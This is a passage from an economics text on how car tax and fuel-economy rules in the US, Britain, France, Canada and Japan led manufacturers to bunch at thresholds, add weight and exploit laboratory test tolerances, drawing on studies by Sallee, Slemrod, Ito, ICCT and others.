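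EPA's *Gas Guzzler Tax* page, last updated in February 2026, explains that light trucks are exempt because they were not widely available in 1978 and people rarely used them for non-commercial purposes. Their share of new passenger vehicles rose from roughly a fifth in the late 1970s to roughly three fifths by the early 2020s. The exemption remains in force, although the reason for it no longer holds.

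Sallee and Slemrod show that the tax probably contributed to the shift. In 1985 the tax began to apply to cars rated above 20 mpg. Around then, the market share of cars rated between 20 and 22.5 mpg dropped steeply, while the share of light trucks in the same range jumped. Sallee interprets this as manufacturers designing vehicles to qualify as trucks. An earlier draft by Sallee and Slemrod gives the Chevrolet HHR and the Chrysler PT Cruiser, both of which resemble ordinary cars, as later examples.

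Trucks also faced looser fleet standards, and many buyers liked SUVs, so the timing alone cannot show how much of the shift the tax caused. But something similar happened in Chile. When the country taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered rear seats.

### Bunching at the steps

Since 1991, every step in the gas guzzler tax has fallen at a rating ending in .5, so a model rated at 18.5 mpg owes less than one rated at 18.4. If manufacturers ignored the steps, ratings ending in .4 and .5 should be about equally common. Sallee and Slemrod examined 1,221 entries for 1991 to 2009 in the Internal Revenue Service's list of taxed models and found 150 ratings ending in .5 and 99 ending in .4. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

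The tax service's list leaves out cars that escaped the tax, so for the 22.5 mpg threshold Sallee and Slemrod reconstructed ratings from EPA test data for 1998 to 2007. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of ratings, excluding cars within 1 mpg of the threshold, and used it to predict how the excluded cars would be distributed without the tax. The predicted share above the threshold was 57 per cent, but the actual share was 82 per cent. If the tax did not change the number of cars in this range, almost three fifths of those that would have been below the threshold escaped the tax.

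Several checks support the conclusion that manufacturers did this on purpose:

- Ratings of light trucks in the same mpg range, which owe no tax, do not bunch at .5. Neither do those of cars well above the threshold.
- Models with higher sales are more likely to be on the favourable side of a step. This makes sense if an adjustment has a fixed cost, which a manufacturer can spread over more cars.
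- Most of the exceptions are extremely expensive cars with very low fuel economy, whose buyers may not care about a few hundred dollars.

Manufacturers can make such adjustments late in development, once a prototype test shows how close the car is to a step. They can use low-friction lubricants, change the tyres, reprogram the engine or fit panels under the car to smooth the airflow. Some manual gearboxes force the driver from first gear straight into fourth at certain speeds. Car enthusiasts widely believe that manufacturers added this feature to reduce the tax, and kits to disable it are on sale.

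Canada's scheme was closer to an experiment. In March 2007 the government surprised manufacturers with stepped rebates of up to $2,000 for economical vehicles and stepped taxes of up to $4,000 for vehicles with high fuel consumption. The 2007 models were already in production, but manufacturers could still alter the 2008 ones. Sallee and Slemrod matched 812 models across the two years. Of the 46 whose tax or rebate changed, 41 moved to a better step and 5 to a worse one. General progress in fuel economy could explain some of those moves, but not the pattern near the steps. Among models that had been within 0.3 litres per 100 kilometres of a better step and whose fuel economy changed, 26 ended up on the better side by 0.2 litres or less, while only 3 missed it by 0.2 litres or less.

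Steps with no tax or subsidy attached can have the same effect. US fuel economy labels show whole numbers, so 29.5 mpg becomes 30 while 29.4 becomes 29. Unrounded city ratings bunch just above the rounding point, especially those of Chrysler, Ford and General Motors.

### What the steps cost

The gas guzzler tax averages about $800 per mpg, and Sallee and Slemrod assume that one more mpg is also worth $800 to society. Under a smooth tax, improving by 0.1 mpg would then save a manufacturer $80. Under a tax with $800 steps, going from 18.4 to 18.5 mpg saves $800, but going from 18.5 to 19.4 saves nothing. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to spend almost $800 on an improvement worth $80, and to skip cheap improvements that don't reach the next step.

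Sallee and Slemrod use the observed bunching to estimate that late adjustments earned manufacturers an average of $4,766 per mpg. The cheapest adjustments cost almost nothing and the most expensive cost nearly as much as the reward, so they take the average cost to be half the reward, or $2,383. Subtracting the $800 benefit leaves a loss of $1,583 for each mpg gained. The loss averages $10.50 per car across all cars subject to the tax. A smooth tax would have produced a gain of $2.70 per car from late adjustments.

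Whether the result is a loss or a gain depends on the $800 assumption. If an extra mpg were worth more than $2,383 to society, even these adjustments would be worthwhile. The calculation also leaves out cars that escaped the tax at 22.5 mpg, where the response was strongest, and manufacturers' decisions about engines and weight, which are made years earlier and which the tax may have improved. A loss of $10.50 is small compared with a tax of at least $1,000 per car. The case against steps is that a smooth schedule based on the same test would avoid the loss and require little more than a slightly longer calculation.

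### Britain's CO2 bands

Britain began basing vehicle excise duty (VED), its annual car tax, on official CO2 emissions in 2001. Owners of cars first registered between March 2001 and March 2017 still pay by CO2 band. The 2025–26 rates in Comcar's *Vehicle Excise Duty* range from £0 for cars emitting up to 100 grams per kilometre to £760 for those emitting more than 255.

Some of the steps are steep. The tax is £35 a year on a car that emits 120 grams of CO2 per kilometre and £165 on one that emits 121 grams. For someone who drives 10,000 kilometres a year, the extra gram adds up to 10 kilograms of CO2, so the step is equivalent to a tax of £13,000 per tonne. Fuel duty, at 52.95p a litre, is about £230 per tonne of CO2 from petrol. It has no steps and depends on how far people drive.

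As new cars' emissions fell, the government did not lower the tax bands to match. *Vehicle Excise Duty* (2015), a government policy note, gives average new-car emissions of 178 grams in 2001 and 125 grams by 2015. On the Comcar schedule, an owner would pay £345 a year for an average new car from 2001 and £165 for one from 2015. The government set the limit for paying no duty at 100 grams in 2003, when the average was 173. CAR magazine's *Budget 2015* (2015) reports the Chancellor's claim that by 2017 over three quarters of new cars would be charged no duty in their first year.

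Cars had become cleaner, at least in the official test, as the policy intended, so this was not drift. But the government also wanted revenue, and a fixed schedule raises less as the taxed emissions fall. It also stops distinguishing between cars once most of them are in the lowest bands.

For cars registered from April 2017, the government kept CO2 bands only for the first year, with rates from £0 to £2,000. From the second year, all cars except zero-emission ones paid a flat £140, plus £310 a year for five years if the list price was above £40,000. The government expected the reform to raise an extra £1.4 billion a year by 2020–21. The OBR, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, says the change made receipts less sensitive to improvements in fuel efficiency.

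This protected revenue partly by weakening the link with CO2. Under the 2017 rates, the tax on a car emitting 180 grams was £660 higher in the first year than on one emitting 105 grams, but the two were taxed the same every year after that. Under the older bands, at 2025–26 rates, the difference is £325 every year, or £3,250 over ten years. The government argued that higher first-year rates would strengthen the incentive when people choose a new car. That is reasonable for new cars, but VED gives no CO2 signal to someone choosing between used cars registered since April 2017.

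Electric cars exposed the revenue problem most clearly, because they emit no exhaust CO2 and their drivers pay no fuel duty. They have been liable for VED since April 2025. The House of Commons Library's *Budget 2026 and Finance Bill 2026-27* gives their 2026–27 rates as £10 in the first year and the standard £200 after that, while the highest first-year rate for other cars is £5,690. The supplement for expensive cars is now £440 a year, and it starts at a list price of £50,000 for electric cars and £40,000 for others.

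The government also plans a mileage tax from April 2028, at 3p a mile for electric cars and 1.5p for plug-in hybrids, whose drivers already pay some fuel duty. The driver of a petrol car that burns 6 litres per 100 kilometres pays about 5p a mile in fuel duty. Drivers would estimate their mileage in advance and settle the difference after an odometer check, usually at the annual roadworthiness test. Because the tax would be based on distance driven, it would have no CO2 bands that could become outdated. The OBR expects the tax to reduce electric car sales by about 440,000 over the forecast period, although other measures would offset most of that.

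### France's bonus-malus

France planned from the start to move its thresholds. Its *bonus-malus*, introduced in January 2008, gave buyers of low-emission cars a rebate (the bonus) and charged buyers of high-emission cars a fee (the malus). *The Environmental Effect of Green Taxation* (D’Haultfœuille, Givord and Boutin, 2013) explains that the government said it would lower the thresholds by 5 grams every two years, to give manufacturers time to adapt. A timetable like this is predictable, whereas Japan's fuel economy standards move with the best product on the market.

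In 2008 buyers received €200 for a car emitting 121–130 grams of CO2 per kilometre, €700 for 101–120 grams and €1,000 for 61–100 grams. A car emitting 60 grams or less earned €5,000, but hardly any existed. Buyers paid nothing extra between 131 and 160 grams, and above 160 grams the fee rose from €200 to €2,600. By 2025 the fee began at 113 grams, but the official test had changed, so the two thresholds are not strictly comparable.

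Buyers responded quickly, and the share of sales in the 101–120 gram class rose from about 20 per cent at the end of 2007 to nearly 50 per cent in early 2009. But average emissions of new cars fell only about 5 per cent below their earlier trend, because many buyers chose a car at 120 grams instead of one at 121 or 122. Total sales also rose by about 13 per cent, despite a slowing economy and rising fuel prices. The government had expected the scheme to pay for itself, but it cost €285 million in 2008.

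D'Haultfœuille and colleagues estimated the scheme's effect on total emissions. They compared all new-car registrations by private buyers in September–November 2007 with those in March–May 2008, leaving out the months between because buyers of high-emission cars had rushed to beat the fee. They used the changes in each class to work out what people would have bought without the scheme. They then used a national travel survey to estimate how much more people drive when fuel costs per kilometre fall, and added 5.5 tonnes of CO2 for every tonne of car manufactured.

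| Effect on CO2, in thousand tonnes per quarter | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers choose lower-emission cars | −80.5 | −911.0 |
| Drivers of economical cars drive more | +6.1 | +499.4 |
| More people have cars | +10.9 | +1,734.0 |
| Factories build more cars | +232.0 | +232.0 |
| Owners replace cars sooner or later | not counted | −506.0 |
| Total | +168.8 | +1,048.5 |

The totals represent increases in emissions from cars of 1.2 per cent in the short run and 9.2 per cent in the long run. The short-run result is fairly convincing, because a similar comparison for the previous year, when there was no scheme, finds no significant effect. The long-run result is much less certain, because it assumes that the sales boost of early 2008 continues until the whole fleet has turned over, leaving France with 8.9 per cent more cars. Some people who bought cars in early 2008 may only have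 bought them earlier than planned. The study also excludes manufacturers' responses, although a simulation in which every new car becomes 5 per cent more efficient still gives a long-run increase in emissions.

The rebates were the main problem. If the government had moved each rebate down one class, so that a car at 115 grams earned €200 instead of €700, the estimated long-run effect would have been a small fall in emissions, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lowering the thresholds on a timetable could gradually correct such a mistake, but it could not stop buyers from choosing cars just below each new threshold.

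Other assessments of the scheme are more favourable. A later study by D'Haultfoeuille, Durrmeyer and Février finds that buyers came to prefer low-emission cars for reasons beyond price around the time France introduced energy labels and the bonus-malus. This shift accounts for 40 per cent of the fall in average new-car emissions over the period. Dauteuil, Hanafi and Jousseaume (2020), in *Environmental Taxation in France*, judge that the bonus-malus reduced CO2 from new vehicles but had rebound effects. Their judgement is compatible with the earlier study, since average emissions per kilometre can fall while total emissions rise.

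### The swing to diesel

CO2 taxes also favoured diesel cars. Burning a litre of diesel produces about 2.65 kilograms of CO2, compared with 2.3 for petrol, but diesel engines use fewer litres. If a petrol car burns 6 litres per 100 kilometres and its diesel equivalent burns 4.5, they emit 138 and 119 grams of CO2 per kilometre. Under the older British bands, at 2025–26 rates, the annual tax is £195 for the petrol car and £35 for the diesel. In France in 2008, a buyer received a €700 rebate for the diesel and none for the petrol car.

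The CO2 figures in this comparison are correct, and a buyer who chose the diesel did what the tax encouraged. But diesel engines emit more nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs. Diesel engines burn fuel with excess air, and the oxygen left in the exhaust prevents the kind of catalytic converter used in petrol cars from removing NOx. From 2005, European limits allowed new diesel cars 0.25 grams of NOx per kilometre and new petrol cars 0.08. On the road, many diesels emitted far more than their limit.

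Over 10,000 kilometres, the diesel in the example saves 190 kilograms of CO2 and, if both cars just meet their NOx limits, emits an extra 1.7 kilograms of NOx. At the €32 per tonne of CO2 that D'Haultfœuille and colleagues use, the saving is worth about €6. The extra NOx outweighs it if each kilogram does more than about €3.60 of damage, and estimates for European cities are commonly higher. With CO2 at €100 per tonne, the break-even point would be about €11 per kilogram, and whether the CO2 saving outweighed the extra NOx would depend more on where people drove.

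CO2 taxes reinforced a shift to diesel that also had other causes. In Britain, diesel's share of new cars rose from about 18 per cent in 2001 to about half in the early 2010s, but VED was probably not the main cause. Diesel engines had become quieter and more powerful, and from 2002 Britain also taxed company cars by CO2, which affected many drivers' tax bills much more than VED did. In France, diesels already made up nearly three quarters of new-car sales before the bonus-malus, largely because diesel fuel carried less tax than petrol.

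British officials had some idea of the problem, because the 2002 company car tax included a surcharge for diesels. Since April 2018, new diesel cars that do not meet a stricter NOx standard in road tests have paid first-year VED as if they were one CO2 band higher. This makes the charge for NOx depend on how much CO2 the car emits. On the 2017 rates, moving up a band adds £40 to the tax on a car emitting 120 grams of CO2 per kilometre and £300 to the tax on one emitting 160 grams, even if both emit the same amount of NOx.

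## Japan's Top Runner standards and weight classes

Japan's Top Runner programme bases efficiency targets on the best product on the market, so the targets should rise as products improve. This would avoid the problem with the American gas guzzler tax, whose threshold has stayed at 22.5 mpg since 1986. Japan created the programme in 1998 by revising its Energy Conservation Law. It began with 11 kinds of product, including cars and air conditioners, and covered 31 by 2015, according to the official guide *Top Runner Program* (2015).

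### How officials set a target

Officials first divide a product into classes. For cars they use weight, because heavier cars burn more fuel. They then find the most efficient product on sale in each class. They ask manufacturers what improvements are in development, and estimate how much better the best product could be by a target year, usually three to ten years away. The best product's figure plus the expected improvement becomes the target for the class. Each manufacturer has to meet the target on average, so it can still sell some inefficient models if it sells enough efficient ones.

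The targets for fiscal year 2015 come from the Advisory Committee for Natural Resources and Energy and Council for Transport Policy's *Final Report of Joint Meeting* (2007), which used cars sold in fiscal 2004 as the benchmark. Passenger cars weighing 1,196 to 1,310 kilograms had a target of 17.2 kilometres per litre (km/L), or about 5.8 litres per 100 kilometres.

The committees estimated how much each new technology would change fuel economy. A continuously variable transmission, which has no fixed gears, would improve it by 7 per cent and electric power steering by 2 per cent, while new safety equipment would reduce it by up to 1.4 per cent. If the best car in a class did 15.0 km/L with neither technology, adding both would bring it to 16.4 km/L, and a 1 per cent loss to safety equipment would lower that to 16.2. The committees also allowed for how widely each technology would spread by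 2015, and smoothed the results so that no class had a much harder target than the classes next to it.

Like the gas guzzler rating, the official average is based on fuel burned per unit of distance. If a manufacturer sells equal numbers of two models in the class with a 17.2 km/L target, one achieving 15 km/L and the other 20 km/L, the simple average is 17.5 km/L. The official average is 17.1 km/L, so the manufacturer narrowly misses the target.

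### Which cars count as the best

In fiscal 2004 the most efficient car in the 1,196–1,310 kilogram class was almost certainly Toyota's Prius, a hybrid officially rated at up to 35.5 km/L. That rating came from an older test that gave somewhat higher figures, but it was still about twice the 2015 target.

The committees had excluded hybrids from the benchmark. Hybrids made up only 2 per cent of petrol passenger cars, they were expensive, and only certain manufacturers made them. The committees argued that a target based on hybrids would force every manufacturer to switch all its models and would push out other promising technologies. They also excluded diesels and cars with manual gearboxes, because too few people bought them. All three still affected the targets indirectly, since the committees counted their expected growth as a source of future improvement.

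These exclusions follow from a general rule in the official guide, which excludes "specialty goods". These include products that use an unusual technology with a small market share and an uncertain future. The rule is sensible, but it makes the benchmark the best *ordinary* product, and officials decide what is ordinary. A car far ahead of its rivals may affect the target less than one slightly ahead.

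The width of the classes also matters. The guide gives the example of a single class for televisions from 15 to 21 inches. The 15-inch sets would use the least electricity and set the target, and no 21-inch set could meet it. Narrower classes avoid this, but a heavy car then competes only with other heavy cars, so buyers who switch to heavier cars can burn more fuel without any manufacturer missing a target.

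### Results and the gap between rounds

Manufacturers have met the car targets early. About 80 per cent of the petrol passenger cars shipped in fiscal 2004 already met the 2010 standards. Konishi and Managi report in *Do Regulatory Loopholes Distort Technical Change?* that the industry met those standards in every weight class by 2005 and the 2015 standards by 2012. The official guide claims that every product category improved by more than expected, but its own table of results shows identical forecast and actual gains for one product.

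Successive targets for a petrol car weighing 1,250 kilograms show how the standards have tightened:

| Target year | Year officials set it | Target | Official test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1999 | 16.0 km/L | 10·15 mode |
| 2015 | 2007 | 17.2 km/L | JC08 |
| 2020 | 2013 | 20.3 km/L | JC08 |
| 2030 | 2019 | 25.7 km/L | WLTC |

Only the 2015 and 2020 figures are directly comparable, because the test changed before and after them. The target rose by 18 per cent between those two rounds.

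The standards are based on cars from a past year and do not change each year as the best product improves. The 2015 targets used cars that were 11 years old when the targets took effect, and the 2030 targets use cars from fiscal 2016. Officials forecast progress over the intervening years, so a target becomes outdated if the forecast is too low. This seems to have happened with the 2015 targets, which the industry reached three years early. Manufacturers could then have complied without further improvement until the next targets took effect in 2020, although they had reason to prepare for those targets and could earn tax breaks in the meantime.

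The 2030 standards require new passenger cars to average 25.4 km/L, 32.4 per cent more than in fiscal 2016. ICCT's *Japan 2030 Fuel Economy Standards* (2019) says officials assumed that electric and plug-in hybrid cars would make up 20 per cent of sales by then. If they do, and half of them are plug-in hybrids, other cars need to average only 23.6 km/L, an improvement of 22.8 per cent. IEA's *Fuel economy in Japan* puts the combined share of electric and plug-in hybrid cars in 2019 at 0.8 per cent. The 2030 target therefore depends heavily on a forecast of electric and plug-in hybrid sales, as well as on the best cars of 2016.

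Top Runner gives officials a routine for replacing old targets, though it helps only if the government starts it often enough. Officials don't have to defend a new target from scratch, because a car already on sale shows that much of it is achievable. According to the guide, a new standard generally takes about a year and a half to go from proposal to law.

### Would a manufacturer hold back its best car?

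A manufacturer that launches an exceptionally efficient car may raise the target for every car in its class, including the manufacturer's own less efficient models. Economists call this a *ratchet effect*. The manufacturer could avoid this most simply by delaying the launch until officials had finished surveying the market.

There is little direct evidence that carmakers have held back their best cars to avoid stricter targets, though Konishi and Managi allowed for the possibility in their statistics. The manufacturer with the best car also has reasons to sell it, because the car raises its own average and attracts buyers, and a tougher target usually hurts rivals more. Manufacturers would all gain if none of them moved ahead, and the 280 PS agreement shows that the Japanese industry could sustain that kind of restraint. But manufacturers met two sets of targets years early, which they would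 not have done if they were worried about the ratchet, because the government responded each time with stricter targets.

An easier way for a manufacturer to get a lower target would be to understate its future progress, which wouldn't require giving up any sales. Officials rely partly on manufacturers to tell them which technologies will be ready. Early compliance with the targets is consistent with such understatement, though manufacturers may simply have made more progress than anyone expected.

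### A fine of one million yen

If a manufacturer misses its target, the government can advise it to improve, then publish the advice, and then issue an order. The manufacturer can be fined only if it disobeys the order, and the fine is at most one million yen (about $9,300 at the 2019 exchange rate).

Fines elsewhere have been much larger because they depend on the number of cars. Konishi and Managi give the American fine as $55 per car for each mpg of shortfall, so a manufacturer that sold 100,000 cars and missed by 1 mpg would have owed $5.5 million. Congress cut this fine to zero in 2025. The European Union charges €95 per car for each gram of CO2 per kilometre above the target, or €9.5 million for 100,000 cars that miss by one gram.

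Japanese manufacturers nevertheless take the targets seriously. Konishi and Managi suggest that the companies fear damage to their reputations and the loss of sales to public bodies, and note that Mitsubishi even inflated its fuel economy ratings. Tax breaks linked to the standards since 2009 have also given manufacturers a financial reason to meet them. Japan is therefore weak evidence that small fines work in general. A foreign company with few Japanese customers, or one already in financial trouble, might have less to lose from bad publicity.

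### How extra weight lowered the target

Officials based the boundaries between weight classes on the flywheel settings used in laboratory fuel economy tests. During a test, the car's wheels turn a roller connected to a flywheel, which simulates the car's weight. The settings come in fixed steps, and officials gave all cars tested at the same setting the same target. They reasoned that a wider class would penalise its heavier cars for being tested at a heavier setting rather than for their engineering.

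As a result, the target fell suddenly at certain weights. Under the 2010 standards, a petrol car weighing 1,265 kilograms had a target of 16.0 km/L, and one more kilogram lowered it to 13.0, a drop of 19 per cent. The extra kilogram also moved the car from a 1,250 kilogram flywheel to a 1,500 kilogram one, which offset part of this gain by lowering its measured fuel economy. But 20 per cent more simulated weight normally lowers fuel economy by well under 19 per cent, so the target was still easier to meet.

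The steps also discouraged manufacturers from making cars lighter. Under the 2015 standards, removing 20 kilograms from a 1,320 kilogram car raised its target from 15.8 to 17.2 km/L.

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for evidence that manufacturers had added weight for this reason. They used government data on every new car model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, which covered 1,100 to 1,700 versions a year, and counted the versions in each 10-kilogram weight interval. The intervals at the weight-class boundaries held more than twice as many versions as those around them. When the boundaries changed, the peaks moved to the new ones, which is hard to explain except by the standards.

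To measure the effect, Ito and Sallee fitted a smooth curve to the counts, much as Sallee and Slemrod did for the gas guzzler tax. If the curve predicts 40 versions at a boundary and there are 100, the excess is about 60. Ito and Sallee assumed that these 60 would otherwise have been lighter, so they raised the curve until its total matched the number of versions in the data.

They estimated that manufacturers had added weight to 10 per cent of model versions (not 10 per cent of cars sold), by an average of 110 kilograms. The data do not record what any particular car would otherwise have weighed, so the 110-kilogram estimate is less certain than the bunching.

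Heavier cars are more dangerous to other people in a crash. Ito and Sallee's self-described back-of-the-envelope estimate puts the cost of this extra danger at around $1 billion a year. Their earlier draft, from February 2014, put it at $686 million, or $1,525 per affected car. Dividing the total by the per-car figure gives about 450,000 affected cars, roughly a tenth of annual sales, so the draft seems to have applied the share of model versions directly to sales. The two totals differ enough that either should probably be treated as a rough order of magnitude.

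Ito and Sallee published the final version in 2018. High's (2018) University of Chicago summary, *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds*, repeats the figures of 10 per cent and 110 kilograms but gives no dollar estimate of the crash costs.

### Would a single target be cheaper?

Weight classes make Top Runner an *attribute-based standard*, meaning that its strictness depends on another feature of the product. Ito and Sallee show that such a standard works like a pair of subsidies, here one for fuel economy and one for weight. Suppose raising fuel economy by 1 km/L costs a manufacturer ¥50,000 per car. If adding 100 kilograms lowers the target by 0.85 km/L, the extra weight saves the manufacturer ¥42,500 in compliance costs, before counting the fuel economy the car loses by being heavier. In general, the subsidy for each kilogram is the cost of one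 more km/L multiplied by the amount the target falls per kilogram.

The alternative is a *flat* standard, which sets the same target for every car. It gives automakers no reason to add weight, but it makes improvements cost more than they need to. A large car might need an expensive redesign to meet the target, while a small car already meets it and could improve further for very little. It would be cheaper to improve the small car more and the large car less.

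Under credit trading, a manufacturer that beats the target can sell its surplus to one that misses, and the price of credits gives both the same incentive to save fuel. Ito and Sallee prove that, in their model, the best standard with trading is flat, with one target for all weights. Without trading, some slope is worthwhile because it reduces the burden on cars that find compliance expensive, but it should be gentler than the actual relationship between weight and fuel economy, to limit the reward for adding weight. Japanese and American officials instead fitted their slopes to data on existing cars, which would be right only if manufacturers couldn't change the attribute that sets the target.

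From 2009 the Japanese government subsidised individual models that beat a fuel economy threshold for their weight. A manufacturer could qualify by improving fuel economy, adding weight to lower the threshold, or both. Its choice revealed which was cheaper, so Ito and Sallee used data on cars sold in 2008 and 2012 to estimate the cost of each. In their simulations, the weight-based standard cost less than a flat standard without trading but twice as much as a flat standard with trading.

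Japan does not allow manufacturers to trade credits, so the flat standard it could adopt most easily is one without trading, and its weight-based standard may be better than that. The advantage of a flat standard with trading also depends on a competitive market for credits. Japan has only a handful of large carmakers, and one of them might keep its surplus credits rather than help a rival by selling them.

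The 2030 standards keep weight as the attribute but remove the steps. METI's *Passenger Vehicles*, a page from Japan's economy ministry, gives the formula:

target in km/L = 30.65 − 0.000852 × M − 0.00000247 × M²

M is the car's weight in kilograms. The target is 23.8 km/L for a 1,500 kilogram car and 23.0 km/L for a 1,600 kilogram car, and it stays at 9.5 km/L from 2,759 kilograms up. One extra kilogram no longer changes the target much, so manufacturers have no reason to aim for particular weights. But adding weight still lowers the target, which offsets at least part of the fuel economy the car loses.

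### Footprint rules in the United States

American fuel economy standards for cars used a flat target of 27.5 mpg until the 2011 model year. The target now depends on a car's *footprint*, the area of the rectangle between its four wheels. In 2012 the Honda Fit, with a footprint of 40 square feet, had a target of 36.2 mpg, while the Chrysler 300, with 53 square feet, had a target of 29.4, an average drop of about half an mpg per extra square foot.

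Footprint is harder to change than weight. A manufacturer can add weight with equipment or thicker materials, but to increase the footprint it has to move the wheels, which usually means waiting for a major redesign. Under a footprint standard, removing weight leaves the target unchanged, so manufacturers get the full benefit of making a car lighter. The American targets change smoothly with footprint, so there are no boundaries at which cars could bunch.

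These are advantages over Japan's system, but manufacturers can still enlarge a car when they redesign it. Ito and Sallee cite a simulation by Whitefoot and Skerlos (2012) that predicted that larger footprints would be a major response to tighter standards. American cars and trucks have grown since then, but buyers' tastes and the looser targets for light trucks also encouraged this. Researchers cannot use bunching to separate the causes because the American targets vary smoothly with footprint. The United States also introduced credit trading between manufacturers in 2012, which removed the main economic reason for basing targets on footprint.

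### Fairness and technology

Attribute-based standards are also defended for how they distribute costs among companies. Under a flat standard with trading, companies that specialise in large cars would have to buy credits from companies that specialise in small ones. The total cost might be lower, but it would fall mostly on the makers of large cars and their customers. Ito and Sallee report claims that the American rule favours Detroit's manufacturers over Asian rivals, and that Europe's weight-based rule favours German manufacturers over French and Italian ones. Whether this is fair depends partly on whether companies that chose to build large cars deserve protection.

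Konishi and Managi's results from Japan count against another argument made by supporters of attribute-based standards, that they encourage new technology because a manufacturer can't comply just by selling smaller cars. They studied new models launched between 2004 and 2012, excluding hybrids and diesels, and compared weight classes where the target fell steeply as weight rose with those where it fell gently. After allowing for weight and power, a one-unit increase in their measure of steepness reduced the rate of improvement in fuel economy by 13 to 19 percentage points. The upper figure is about a third of the improvement over the whole period. Manufacturers seem to have put less effort into technology where adding weight was an easier way to comply. Because the study compares steep slopes with gentle ones, it does not show how a flat standard would have performed.

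The safety argument, that large cars protect their occupants, is weaker. Buyers already have a reason to pay for their own protection, and the standard encourages them to choose cars that are more dangerous to everyone else.

A government could protect manufacturers of large cars without rewarding extra weight. It could set a flat standard with trading and give each company free credits based on the average weight of its cars in some past year. As with the one-time allocation of power plant allowances, a company could not get more free credits by changing what it built afterwards. The government would have to keep the base year fixed and decide how many credits to give a new manufacturer with no past sales.

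## Laboratory test cycles and defeat devices

The CO2 taxes and fuel economy standards described so far all rely on laboratory figures. A manufacturer obtains these figures during type approval, before a model goes on sale, from tests of one or a few sample cars. In Europe the manufacturer pays the company that supervises the test and can apply to the approval authority of any EU country.

### How the test works

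In a laboratory emissions test, a driver follows a *test cycle*, a fixed schedule of speeds over time, with the car's wheels turning the rollers of a chassis dynamometer while instruments analyse the exhaust. Until 2017, Europe tested new models on the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which lasted 1,180 seconds and covered about 11 kilometres. It consisted of four identical stretches of gentle town driving and a faster stretch that reached 120 km/h for a few seconds. The car stood still for almost a quarter of the test.

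The rollers have to resist the wheels as much as the air and the road would. To measure this resistance, the manufacturer lets the car coast in neutral on a test track and times how quickly it slows. Suppose a 1,400 kilogram car takes 12 seconds to slow from 85 to 75 km/h, a drop of 2.78 metres per second. The force slowing it at around 80 km/h is about 1,400 × 2.78 ÷ 12, or 324 newtons. Repeating the measurement at other speeds gives the car's *road load*, which technicians then reproduce on the dynamometer.

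The test has to be repeatable because governments compare its result with a limit, a tax band or the result for another company's car. On a public road, a headwind or a traffic jam can easily change a car's emissions by more than the gram that separates two British tax bands. In a laboratory, the same car should give nearly the same result every time.

But a repeatable test is also predictable. The manufacturer knows years in advance the car's speed at every second of the test, the room's temperature and which equipment will be switched off. It can use this to exploit the tolerances in the rules, to design a car that does especially well on the cycle, or to program the car to detect the test and behave differently.

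### Tolerances in the old European test

No driver can follow a speed trace exactly, so a test without tolerances would produce many invalid runs, as TNO (2014), a Dutch research organisation, points out. It recommended correcting the results for deviations from the target values. The NEDC mostly lacked such corrections, so a manufacturer could choose the favourable end of each tolerance. TNO (2012) lists several examples, including charged batteries, low-resistance tyres and warm storage before the test. The main allowances worked as follows:

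- **Battery.** The manufacturer could charge the battery before the test, so that the engine did little work to generate electricity. If the car's electrical system draws 150 watts and would otherwise receive a quarter of the energy in the fuel burned for it, this saves about 4.6 grams of CO2 per kilometre. In normal driving, the engine has to recharge the battery.
- **Tyres and wheels.** Low-resistance tyres and carefully aligned wheels made the car coast for longer. If the car in the example took 13 seconds to slow down instead of 12, its road load at that speed would fall by 8 per cent.
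- **Temperature.** The car could spend the hours before the test in a room at close to 30°C, which made its oil thinner and reduced friction after a cold start.
- **Speed.** The driver could stay up to 2 km/h below the trace.
- **Declared value.** The manufacturer could declare a CO2 figure up to 4 per cent below the measured one. A car measured at 124.8 grams could therefore go on record at 120, which in Britain reduces the annual tax from £165 to £35 under the older bands.

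Together, these small allowances lowered official CO2 values. TNO (2016) reports that independent tests following the NEDC procedure produced CO2 values about 20 grams per kilometre above the official ones. This difference arose on the dynamometer alone and excludes the effect of favourable road loads. According to Zemo's *TNO report says that CO2 reductions are overstated due to test-cycle 'flexibilities'*, an earlier TNO study for the European Commission attributed at least a third of the official decline in CO2, or 9 grams per kilometre, to how manufacturers used the test procedures.

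### Tuning the car to the cycle

A manufacturer can also fit technology that saves more fuel in the test than on the road. A stop-start system switches off the engine when the car is stationary, so it saves fuel in a test where the car stands still for almost a quarter of the time, but none on a motorway. Similarly, a small engine uses less fuel at the low speeds of the NEDC, but *Supporting analysis on real-world light-duty vehicle CO2 emissions* (Ligterink, Smokers and colleagues, 2016) found that small, light cars had no such relative advantage at high speeds.

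Fitting a stop-start system to improve a test result is only partly gaming, because the system does save fuel in town. But the test exaggerates that saving and gives the manufacturer less reason to reduce air resistance at 130 km/h.

### The growing gap under the NEDC

The best evidence on how far official CO2 figures drifted from emissions on the road comes from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group. In *From Laboratory to Road*, Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019) combined 15 sources from eight countries, covering about 1.3 million cars. These included websites where drivers log their fuel use, fuel-card records for company cars, magazine road tests and a German household survey. The researchers averaged private and company cars separately and gave each group equal weight.

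New cars in 2001 emitted about 8 per cent more CO2 on the road than in the official test. By 2017 the gap had grown to 39 per cent. A new car officially rated at 5 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres would therefore have used about 5.4 litres on the road in 2001 and about 7 litres in 2017.

Drivers who log their fuel use may not be typical, but the German household survey, which was designed to be representative, gave similar results to the largest of the websites. The gap also grew in all 15 sources. Its exact size is less certain. Individual sources ranged from 29 to 48 per cent in 2017. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2017) put the gap at 9 per cent for 2001 and 42 per cent for 2016, but the later edition lowered the 2016 figure to 40 per cent.

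Most of the emissions reduction that regulators thought they were getting did not occur on the road. Average official emissions fell from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre between 2001 and 2017, or 30 per cent, while estimated road emissions fell from 182 to 163 grams, or 10 per cent. Tietge and colleagues also cite an estimate that 11 European countries lost about €10 billion in car tax revenue in 2016 because of the gap between official and road emissions.

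Ligterink and colleagues conclude that the small gap between official and on-road fuel use in earlier years was "accidental". The NEDC gave too much weight to idling and cold starts and too little to fast driving. All three use a lot of fuel per kilometre, so these errors partly cancelled out. Once engineers had cut the fuel burned while idling, the official figure fell much further than fuel use on the road.

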